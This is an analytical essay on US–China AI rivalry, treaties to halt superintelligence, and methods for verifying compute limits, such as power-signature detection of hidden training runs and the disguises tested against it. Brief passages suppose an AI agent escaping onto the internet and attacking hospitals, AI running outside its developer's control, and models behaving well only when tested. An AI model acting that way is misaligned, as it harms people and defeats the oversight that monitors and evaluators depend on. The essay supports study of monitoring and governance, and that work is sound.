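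Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that each side expects the other to speed up. Abraham and colleagues ask what countries would choose before committing to a race. The two results are compatible, and together they suggest that fear of catastrophe will not stop a race unless each government has some reason to expect the other to stop. A frightening accident might provide that reason if it led the two governments to talk, but it would change nothing if each assumed the other would carry on.

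One of Tan's remedies is to make whoever deploys an unsafe system pay for the damage, which is hard to imagine between nuclear powers with no court above them. The other is for the winner to share the gains. If the winner promised the loser enough to make winning worth 5 and losing −5, the trust dilemma in the worked example would begin at 4.8 per cent instead of 9.1. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly promised civilian nuclear technology to states that gave up the bomb. But nuclear suppliers could share technology as they went along, whereas the winner of a race to superintelligence would have to keep its promise after it no longer needed the loser's cooperation.

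### Do leaders believe in the danger?

Many of the people building advanced AI say it could be catastrophic. Scher and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, giving a 10 to 25 per cent chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". Sam Altman of OpenAI has called superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In 2023 both signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as did leading figures from China, according to Finke.

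But governments, not company heads, would sign a treaty. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which leaves out the possibility that the winner loses control. Defense Secretary Hegseth's readiness to accept "imperfect alignment" suggests that he thinks either that the danger is small or that losing the race would be very bad. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* reports that Xi Jinping has mentioned loss of control in a speech, but says such remarks are hard to interpret.

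Public statements are weak evidence of whether leaders fear superintelligence. A leader who feared it might keep quiet to avoid looking eager for a deal, and one who didn't fear it might talk about the danger to slow a rival down. Each government would also have to convince the other that it was afraid. If one put the risk at 20 per cent and the other at 5, the second would still want to race even if the first stopped, and the first would be right not to trust it.

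Belief in the danger would not be enough on its own, either. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative was falling behind. Americans who said "better dead than Red" during the Cold War accepted a similar gamble with nuclear war.

### Would a lead be decisive, and would it last?

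The political scientist James Fearon doubts that any AI could free its owner from the fear of nuclear retaliation. In his chapter of the Perry World House collection, he notes that North Korea is fairly safe from invasion despite its tiny economy, because it could destroy cities. To disarm a major nuclear power, an attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and bombers all at once. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them.

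The defender could make the task harder still by using decoys and random movements, or by cutting its command systems off from outside networks. Even a perfect missile shield would not be enough, because a state could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities. Fearon allows an exception for AI that could control people's minds, although he thinks people might then have worse problems than nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that people can predict the limits of AI's abilities, and compare the attempt to gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them.

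If Fearon's scepticism about wonder weapons is right, winning the race is worth less and losing it does less harm. Cutting both payoffs in the worked example to a fifth, to 2 and −2, lowers the risk of catastrophe at which the trust dilemma begins to about 2 per cent. That would strengthen the case for a treaty. But an AI too weak to defeat a nuclear power might also be too weak to destroy humanity. If the catastrophe is a fifth as bad too, the threshold returns to 9.1 per cent. Fearon takes no position on the threat from AI that acts on its own.

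Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection, adds that leaders act on what they believe an AI can do. If they wrongly think a rival is about to gain a decisive weapon, they might still attack its data centres.

A lead also has to last long enough for a state to turn a better model into weapons, factories and trained soldiers, and the United States may have little time to do this. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Scher and colleagues, writing in late 2025, estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Spying could shorten the gap.

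It could be long enough if AI began to improve itself very quickly. Advocates of racing and advocates of a treaty mostly agree on this, and both worry more about a sudden leap than about steady progress.

A narrow lead helps negotiators in one way, because the leader gives up less by agreeing to a limit. In the worked example, a leader with a 90 per cent chance of winning prefers a race at any risk below 7.4 per cent, while two evenly matched states never prefer one. A president who expected China to catch up within months would have less to protect than Nixon thought he had when he refused to ban MIRVs.

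### What a treaty might say

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead it through an executive council and try to bring in every other country. If only those two stopped, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years.

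The treaty's main rule would limit the amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. It would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². DeepSeek's R1 took about four times the upper limit, so nobody could train a model of that size again. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

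People could keep using existing models, but owners of more than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would apply to many universities and ordinary businesses as well as the leading AI companies.

If the treaty limited only training, states could shift their efforts to research, since researchers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same amount of computation. The treaty would therefore also restrict research that advances towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier to hide. This may be its most difficult part, because governments would have to tell scientists which ideas they may not pursue, and much of the forbidden research would resemble ordinary computer science. Rendall and colleagues expect that better methods will eventually allow people to build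 superintelligence on widely available hardware, in which case a treaty could only delay it.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their treaty states would give up useful AI, industry and investors would lose money, secrets might be exposed and the United States would lose its lead. They also admit that the political will for the treaty does not exist. They offer the draft partly so that governments have something ready if a crisis changes their minds, and they describe stages by which countries could work up to the treaty.

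The history of arms control offers some encouragement, because rivals have accepted ceilings on important weapons before. The draft treaty is closer to a ceiling than to abolition, as every country would keep the AI it already has. Nobody would have to destroy a superintelligence, since none exists, whereas the Baruch Plan would have required the United States to give up bombs it had already built. But governments would also give up economic growth, and they would lose more of it each year the treaty worked.

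States would also want to know how the agreement would end. Finke compares several ways to end a similar limit on training, signed by China and the members of NATO. If the treaty expired on a fixed date, companies could spend the last months preparing to scale up training as soon as it ended. If it ended after a period without serious AI accidents, someone who wanted to keep it could cause one. A council of experts could decide when AI had become safe enough, but governments might not accept its judgement.

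Finke recommends a first term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If governments could not agree on them in time, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A member could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is roughly the shortest time anyone has taken to build a very large data centre. The other members could then respond if a country outside the treaty began to catch up.

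That plan commits governments to less than a halt of unknown length would, so it should be easier to sign. But a government that regrets signing could easily escape the treaty by rejecting every proposed condition and waiting for the five years to pass. Companies might therefore start preparing for the end of the treaty well before then, which is the problem Finke sees in a fixed date.

### Threatening sabotage instead

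The draft treaty would allow its members to disrupt a forbidden project if sanctions failed. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the threat of disruption could restrain states even without a treaty. They reason that a state that built superintelligence would either lose control of it, endangering everyone, or keep control and be able to dominate everyone else. Other powers would therefore disable the project before it succeeded, starting with covert sabotage and cyberattacks and bombing data centres only as a last resort. A state that expected this would have little reason to begin such a project.

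Hendrycks and his co-authors call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. It needs no signatures or inspectors and relies on states acting in their own interest. Like Katzke and Futerman's warning about war, it starts from the observation that a superpower would try to stop its rival from gaining a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman conclude that racing is too dangerous and that states should agree to stop, while Hendrycks and his co-authors think the danger itself might hold states back.

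In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum support deterrence as an alternative to racing but see a weakness in it. A well-funded project might learn to protect itself against hackers and saboteurs, perhaps with the help of its own AI. The quiet, limited attacks that made the threat believable would then no longer work, and rivals could stop the project only with missiles. In later work with Rendall, they doubt that cyberattacks would be enough even now.

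Covert attacks also make poor warnings. Mueller notes that a country may not know who sabotaged it, and so may not know whom to punish. If a training run fails, its engineers may not be sure whether the cause was an attack or their own mistake.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also weak because each side in the Cold War promised to retaliate after an attack, and a nuclear attack is hard to miss. A state relying on MAIM would have to strike before its rival finished, and nobody has agreed which training run or experiment would justify it. Striking too early might start a war over an ordinary commercial model, while waiting too long would make the threat useless. To choose the right moment, the state would need to know what was happening inside its rival's data centres, and it would need the same information to enforce a treaty.

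## Could an agreement on advanced AI be checked without giving away secrets?

Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, uses a modest hypothetical agreement to test how much rivals could learn about each other's AI projects. Under it, the United States and China would have to declare any training run above a set amount of computation before starting it, and let monitors follow the run. Neither would have to stop or slow down, but each would get warning of what the other was building.

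AI developers, cloud companies and owners of large computing clusters would have to keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A technical secretariat run jointly by the two governments would compare those records with lists of chips and other evidence. If the records and evidence did not match, it could ask to visit the site. Other countries that host large numbers of chips would also have to cooperate.

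Both governments might want this warning if neither expected a small lead to last, because it would spare each a panicked response to a surprise. A government that thought it was months from a decisive advantage would refuse, since the warning would mainly help its rival. Daley assumes the two governments share an interest in warning, and says verification cannot create that interest.

### What monitors would need to know

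Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the task into parts. Monitors must check that a declared run is what the developer claims, that known data centres are not doing undeclared work, and that nobody is hiding other data centres. Each kind of evidence could give away secrets, as the table shows. Most of the examples are Daley's.

| Evidence | Who holds it | What else it could reveal |
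|---|---|---|
| Number and location of chips | Chip makers, cloud companies, data-centre owners | How fast a country could expand its computing in a crisis |
| Electricity use | Power companies and site operators; satellites give rough estimates | When a developer runs experiments and how often its machines fail |
| Traffic between chips and out of the building | Site operators | Which sites do national-security work; customers' messages |
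| The computation itself | The developer | Training methods, and perhaps the model |

Daley places large computing clusters between missile silos and biotechnology on Vaynman and Volpe's two scales. A cluster of thousands of chips is easy to tell apart from most other buildings, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is working for a bank or an army. Its military and civilian uses are also highly integrated, because the same chips may serve commercial customers and intelligence analysts within a single day.

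The reference agreement avoids part of this problem because it covers large training runs whatever their purpose. Monitors would have to distinguish training from other computing, which is easier than distinguishing military from civilian AI. Governments could also reduce integration by keeping large training runs in separate buildings from military and customer work, though companies would then lose some flexibility to move chips between jobs.

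### Can anyone see a training run from outside?

Dodge and Hochberg write that visibility is a condition "impossible to meet with AI". Daley calls a large training run "a reasonably visible industrial event", because it needs chips, power and coordination, and leaves evidence before the model is finished. They disagree partly because they are discussing different things. Dodge and Hochberg mainly mean the use of a finished model, which no satellite could detect, while the reference agreement covers making the model, which takes place in very large buildings.

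The largest of these is Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which can supply its computing equipment with about 1,037 megawatts, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. A Microsoft site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

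Epoch's researchers work from satellite pictures, building permits and company announcements. They often estimate a site's power from the cooling equipment outside it, and about 80 per cent of the time their estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. They can do this in China too. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of power and the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) records that the estimates were 184 megawatts and the equivalent of 89,000 chips until a revision on 6 November.

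Epoch looks mainly for sites of about 100 megawatts or more and warns that it misses many smaller ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch has located the buildings that house only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Intelligence agencies could find more, since Epoch has no spies and was looking mainly for large sites. But satellite searches become unreliable as sites get smaller and look more like ordinary buildings.

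Scher and colleagues, who drafted the treaty to halt superintelligence, note that AI chips also give off a lot of heat, which aircraft and satellites can detect. They think governments could share electricity records more readily than other intelligence because the records are less sensitive. But heat and monthly electricity bills don't show what the chips are computing. A site may run many jobs at once, such as training a model and serving customers.

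### Counting the chips

The secretariat would also need to know how many chips each country had. Koopmanschap and Barten think it could track new ones from the factory, because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. China would have to open its own production to monitoring, because the Horinger site uses Huawei's Ascend chips, which would not appear in Nvidia's sales records.

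Existing chips are harder to track. Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to the companies that own them, and attributes another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. The remaining 3.4 million or so belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Both governments would have to declare their stocks, and inspectors would have to look for undeclared chips.

Rapid growth makes old gaps in the inventory less important. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity the industry adds each quarter has been doubling about every nine months since 2024. If the total grows at that pace, chips made after the signing will provide half of the world's AI computing power within nine months and three-quarters within eighteen. A hidden stock of old chips would therefore fall further behind the frontier, though it could still exceed a fixed threshold.

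A country could also spread one training run over several smaller sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) identifies this as a serious problem for any rule that exempts small sites. The secretariat would have to add up the work done at each site, perhaps across several companies or countries.

### Telling training from other work

Once a data centre has been found, moment-to-moment changes in its power use can help monitors tell whether it is training a model or answering customers' questions. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, repeating this cycle about once a second, so power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm. Customers' questions arrive at irregular times, so answering them produces no such rhythm.

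Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a single meter on a data centre's power supply could pick out this rhythm. When the operator did not try to hide the training, their method detected at least 96 per cent of runs within five minutes. Its false-alarm rate was 1 per cent, or about three false alarms a day if monitors checked every five minutes. Against the best of eight ways of hiding, it detected at least 87 per cent of runs over a full day, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per run. In small experiments, hiding training this way took roughly two to four times as much computation to produce an equally good model.

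These results come from simulated power readings, so nobody yet knows how well the method works at a real data centre. The meter detects a rhythm in power use, so other work with a similar rhythm would also set it off.

Tests on real hardware have so far used single chips. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering seventeen language models and twenty-five kinds of non-AI work. Their software distinguished between training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were new to it.

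They then tried to disguise training in four ways. The software detected three of them at least 99 per cent of the time, even with no earlier examples of that disguise. It detected the fourth only 48 to 88 per cent of the time, until Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule that raised the rate to at least 98 per cent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

Monitors cannot anticipate every way to disguise undeclared work, so *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a method that records the declared work and flags anything that looks different. On one H200 GPU, the method caught all 188 periods of training hidden among declared work, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

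At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Monitors could ignore most of them, because a large training run would set off thousands of chips together, but nobody has tested this at scale. The method also depends on honest recordings of the declared work. If the operator includes training in them, the detector may learn to accept training as normal, with no sign that anything is wrong. Kimpson found that testing the detector with known training exposes only some of these failures, and he did not test it against an operator who adapts to it.

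Detailed power readings can reveal a great deal. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments in which attackers used physical signals from chips to work out a model's structure and even its weights, the numbers that make it up. Their own sensor took ten million readings a second, while the meter in the data-centre simulation needs only two a second. That meter should reveal far less about the model, but it would still show when a developer was training.

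### Evidence from the chips and the network

Chips could record what they compute. Many already have security features that can verify what software they are running. Baker and colleagues think such records could eventually give monitors the most complete view of a chip's work, but each government would have to trust hardware that it did not make. Washington would be unlikely to trust records from a Huawei chip, and Beijing would worry that an Nvidia chip was transmitting more than it should. Ordinary readings of a chip's temperature and power could not replace these records, because the operator controls the software that collects the readings and could fake them.

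*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that neither side would need to trust completely. It would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world and calculate hashes of the data passing through. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Anyone with the file can calculate the same code, but nobody can reconstruct the file from the code.

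The inspectors would receive only the hashes. Later they could pick some at random and ask the operator for the original data, which a secure facility would check without showing it to them. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one. The operator could use optical splitters to copy the light in the cable carrying the hashes to the inspectors and confirm that nothing else was leaving.

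The device would make it hard to get the results of secret work out of the building, but it would not detect the work itself. Inspectors would also have to guard the building against hidden transmitters. The device is still only a design, though Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration model in a few months. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a wider system that rival states could add quickly to existing data centres.

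### Proof without disclosure

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose you want to prove to a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours. She hides them behind her back, sometimes swaps them, then shows them again and asks whether she did. If you are right every time, she learns that the colours differ but not what colour either ball is.

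*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models. A developer first locks in its model with a code that hides the contents but makes later changes detectable. An auditor then chooses a test, and the developer proves what the model scored without revealing the model. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main calculations took 131 seconds and checking the proof took less than half a second. Monitors could use this to confirm that a finished model had passed a safety test.

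The reference agreement needs proof of how much computation went into training, which is much harder to provide. Liang and colleagues report that an earlier system, Kaizen, took about 15 minutes to prove one step of training for a small image-recognition network. At that speed, a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years to prove, and each step in training a frontier model involves far more calculation. Even a perfect proof would cover only a run that the developer declared.

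### Inspectors and insiders

Human inspectors can help check compliance now, while engineers are still developing machines to do it. Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that the American nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Inspectors at an AI developer could interview staff and confirm that chips were where the records placed them. They would also see far more than a power meter can measure.

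A secret project also needs engineers who keep quiet. The American financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests similar rewards for people who report secret AI projects, with asylum for their families. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes are ready to use, but are unsure how well they would work, because their effect depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. A small military team in an authoritarian state would be hard to expose this way.

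Baker and colleagues think six sources of evidence could eventually back one another up. These are features built into chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. They found a plausible answer to every technical difficulty they identified. But they expect that determined states could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until engineers develop and test them much further.

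### How much warning would there be?

Daley points out that if a government finds a secret run only after someone has trained and copied the model, it learns what happened but gets no warning. The time available to find a run depends on the threshold and the size of the data centre. The figures below are rough, and assume that an H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and that training achieves 40 per cent of that speed. Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

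| Size of training run | Time at New Carlisle | Time at Horinger |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations, the limit in the draft superintelligence treaty | 1 hour | 9 hours |
| 10²⁶ operations | 4 days | 5 weeks |
| 5 × 10²⁶ operations, as for Grok 4 | 3 weeks | 6 months |

Annual inspections would be useless at the largest sites, and monthly reports would often come too late. The agreement would need continuous monitoring, a quick way to demand an explanation, and consequences the two governments had agreed on in advance. Daley suggests that the first consequences be closer inspection or the loss of market access.

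### Why a threshold ages

Training computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do, because training methods keep improving. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, then after three years a developer could stay under the treaty's threshold and build a model that would have needed eight times that much computation when the treaty began. Some models also improve when they spend longer working on a question, without further training.

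Compute limits do little to restrain the research behind these gains. Scher cites Barnett (2025), who found that about half of the innovations used in two leading models took fewer than eight H100s to develop. No known method could reliably find every group of chips that small. Researchers still need larger experiments, which are easier to detect, to learn which ideas work in big models.

The computation used to train frontier language models has also grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch. If the threshold matched today's largest training run, two more years of such growth would bring the largest run to 25 times the threshold. Many ordinary commercial models would then exceed it too, and the secretariat would have to monitor them all.

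Whether governments should raise or lower the threshold depends on its purpose. If they want warning that a rival is about to take the lead, they can raise it as the frontier advances. To learn of every model with a particular dangerous ability, they must lower it as training becomes more efficient. Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden sites to become the weak point in that case. Monitors could still watch known chips, but they would have to search more and more buildings for smaller and smaller sites. A lower threshold would also open more businesses, and more of their secrets, to inspection.

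### The feedback loop

Suppose China gives the secretariat monthly totals of chip use. American officials cannot tell from the totals whether there has been an undeclared run, so they ask for hourly figures. China objects that hourly figures would show when its developers run experiments and how often their machines fail. It offers less detail than the Americans asked for, their doubts grow, and Congress demands inspectors inside the buildings.

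Daley calls this a feedback loop. Fear of spying leads a government to limit access, the limits leave doubt about compliance, and the doubt leads to demands for more access. He builds on Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security, adding that these problems make one another worse over time.

AI software that finds signs of a forbidden training run in power records can also combine those records with satellite pictures, job advertisements and research papers to work out a rival's plans. A government that hands over data today must also consider what better software could extract from it in ten years. Vaynman warned of this danger in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*.

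Politicians can keep the loop going on purpose. No monitoring system catches everything, so governments must decide how much doubt to accept, as they did when they negotiated over test-ban inspections in 1963. Opponents of an agreement can treat every imaginable way of cheating as proof that it can't be verified. Some of their objections will expose real faults, but Daley expects others to be attempts to kill the agreement, presented as engineering requirements.

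### Filtering out the secrets

Daley's main remedy is what he calls filterability, which means that a monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else. The inspected country should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on, rather than rely on a promise that inspectors will ignore what they should not see.

By this standard, Cankaya and colleagues' device looks promising, because the operator can read everything sent to the inspectors. A slow power meter also does fairly well, since it never collects the fine detail that could expose a model. A fast sensor on each chip does badly unless something filters its readings before they leave the building. The INF Treaty's X-ray scanner met much the same standard, but inspectors needed it to check only one thing about one kind of object.

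Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is optimistic that new tools could let governments check AI rules without exposing the secrets of states or companies. Daley, who is more cautious, cites work that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but calls it conjecture that filtering would keep secrets from a hostile state across a whole agreement. Several harmless reports may reveal a secret when combined, and the agreement cannot control what intelligence agencies learn from other sources.

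He also wants experts from both sides to test monitoring systems before governments commit to negotiating positions. They would agree on which kinds of cheating to test for, repeat one another's experiments and publish how uncertain the results were, but keep secret how any successful evasion worked. An international group of scientists did similar work on detecting nuclear explosions before governments agreed on the 1996 test ban, but that work took two decades.

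Daley thinks AI would need much shorter rounds of testing, perhaps beginning with separate national exercises or unofficial meetings. Neither government would have to accept a limit on AI to take part. An American and a Chinese team could each fit meters to one of their own data centres and try to hide a training run from the meters. The teams could then compare how often they succeeded.

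## Which parts of AI development and use might still be limited?

A joint exercise in hiding and finding training runs would not commit the United States or China to any limit. Several proposed limits on AI would require them to give up little more than the exercise would, and the two governments have already agreed to some of these in outline. The value of these limits depends on what each side would give up and gain, whether anyone would notice a breach, and how much the two governments have settled.

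### Human control of nuclear launch

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported this in their accounts of the meeting, but they did not sign a treaty or set up a way to check compliance.

Neither side gave up much, since few leaders want a machine to decide whether to start a nuclear war. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar promise in 2022. But a government that keeps this promise gives up the option of a machine that would retaliate if a surprise attack killed its leaders before they could give an order. The Soviet Union built its "dead hand" system for this purpose.

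In return, both sides get a better chance of catching a false alarm. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five and told his superiors it was a false alarm. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the warning.

Petrov's job was to report what the computers had found, and he could not have launched anything himself. The Lima statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the warnings on which a leader would base it. A president who receives a warning from software that missiles will land in ten minutes still makes the decision, but has almost no time to question the software. The 2022 promise was wider because it also covered the actions critical to informing a decision.

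Other countries would almost certainly not notice if a government broke a ban on automatic retaliation, because the software would sit in command posts that no government will open to inspectors. But cheating would bring little benefit. Automatic retaliation deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, so a government that kept the system secret would risk an accident without deterring anyone.

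The promise has hardly developed since 2024. It does not appear in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the official Chinese list of results from President Xi's visit to Washington that September. The promise would be more useful if it also covered early-warning software and included Russia, which has as many nuclear weapons as the United States and was not part of the Lima statement.

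### Human involvement in major military action

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, in southern China, on 19 November 2026. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the television channel CNBC that they had reached an understanding about military AI. AsiaOne quotes him describing it in three ways, which do not mean the same thing:

- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
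- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- No "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.

The first version would forbid weapons that navies have relied on for decades. Many American warships carry a gun called Phalanx, which can detect an incoming missile and shoot at it automatically because a sailor would be too slow. The third version would forbid almost nothing, because a general could approve an invasion and leave every later decision to machines.

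No published text explains what "major" means. A blockade of Taiwan would surely count, but a cyberattack on a power station or a strike by a single drone might not. Udinmwen (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

China has not publicly described the understanding as Bessent did. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Yang and Wang's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), a fuller account in Chinese, adds that Trump proposed closer cooperation on "super intelligence", farm goods and energy. Neither account mentions military decisions. Governments often leave things out of such accounts, so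 Bessent may well be right. But Beijing could later deny having promised anything about its armed forces.

On the narrow reading, the United States gives up nothing, because Pentagon policy has required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force since 2012, for strikes of any size. China's rules are less public, but the Communist Party guards its control over the army and has its own reasons not to let software control a war.

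Requiring a human to approve each step would give both sides some protection against their automated systems escalating in response to each other. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used programs that set prices based on each other's, and the price of a textbook about flies rose to more than $23 million before anyone noticed. Two automated air defence systems could react to each other in a similar way, and a human approver would have a chance to stop them.

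A breach of a rule that humans must order attacks would be hard to prove, because the other side cannot see whether a person or software is controlling a drone. If Chinese missiles hit an American ship, Beijing could say that an officer had ordered the attack. Rules about visible behaviour would be easier to check. For example, the two countries could agree to keep their uncrewed ships and aircraft at least a fixed distance from each other's crewed ones, which a ship's captain could measure.

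### Warnings of AI incidents

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent that gets out onto the internet and disrupts Chinese hospitals. Beijing might mistake this for an attack by the American government. A prompt call from Washington could prevent retaliation and might help Chinese engineers stop the damage.

The two governments worked towards a channel for such calls during 2026. In May, Bessent said they would set up a safety protocol, and that the talks were possible because the United States was "in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). Trade negotiators discussed AI in New York on 20 September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026) reports that they discussed a channel for raising concerns about AI.

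At the summit later that week, Trump and Xi agreed to set up both a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The Chinese and American militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua.

The governments have left most of the details open. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) points out that it is unclear which incidents are serious enough to report or what a report would contain. The governments also have not announced who will staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

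It is also unclear whether the dialogue met on time. The Chinese list of results promised an exchange in November. On 8 October, when a reporter asked for the date, a foreign ministry spokeswoman referred the question to "the responsible authorities", according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. The talks had not taken place by 17 November, two days before the leaders met in Shenzhen. The Chinese accounts of that meeting and Bessent's interview afterwards do not report a separate session of the dialogue. Trump and Xi may have treated their own conversation as the exchange, or officials may have met without announcing it.

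A country that reports an accident to a rival may embarrass itself and reveal a weakness in its models. Private companies run most of the models, so a company would have to tell its government about an accident before the government could warn the rival.

A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union shows how governments can define the events they must report. Each promised to tell the other immediately about any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. The definition was narrow, and officials on both sides could recognise such an accident. A similar agreement on AI might cover the theft of a frontier model, or an AI system that is running outside its developer's control and attacking computers in another country.

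An AI accident would be easier to hide than a nuclear one. The Soviet government said nothing for two days after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, until workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation. An AI accident leaves no such evidence for other countries to find unless it harms someone abroad. Even then, investigators might struggle to tell which country's model was responsible.

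A channel is also useless if nobody answers it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister refused a call from the US secretary of defense. China may see silence as a way to show anger, so a channel run by technical staff might be more likely to keep working through a political quarrel than one between ministers.

### Exchanging tests and safety research

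Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to share good practice for testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command of them, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was a hope for the dialogue, and the governments have not published a list of what they would share.

An exchange like this could reduce accidents that would hurt both countries, though it is not a limit. If Chinese engineers found a way to tell when a model behaves well only because it is being tested, and American companies learned of it and used it, people in both countries would be safer.

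Some safety work is difficult to share because it is also useful for other purposes. A good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon includes the correct answers, which nobody should circulate. Methods that make a model follow instructions more reliably also make it more useful as a product and as a weapon.

The United States faced a similar choice in the early 1990s, when China asked for help with permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. Better locks on Chinese weapons would have made Americans safer. The Clinton administration refused because it thought the information would reveal too much about the design of American warheads.

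Governments could avoid part of this problem by sharing how they run tests while keeping the questions secret. They could also each run the same public test on their own models and compare the results. There would be little to cheat on, though either side could withhold its best methods. Much safety research is already public, so an official exchange would add most by including the results companies keep private, which they will be least willing to share.

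The talks also let each side learn about the other. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former American officials value the talks for what they reveal about China's advances and vulnerabilities. That is a good argument for Washington to take part, but it also gives Beijing a reason to send diplomats who know very little about either.

### Keeping dangerous capabilities from terrorists and criminals

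The United States and China would both be safer if fewer people could use AI to make a disease or hack a bank. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes analysts who name terrorist attacks carried out with AI as a danger both countries share. An agreement to limit access would let the two keep these capabilities while denying them to others, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did for the nuclear powers with the bomb.

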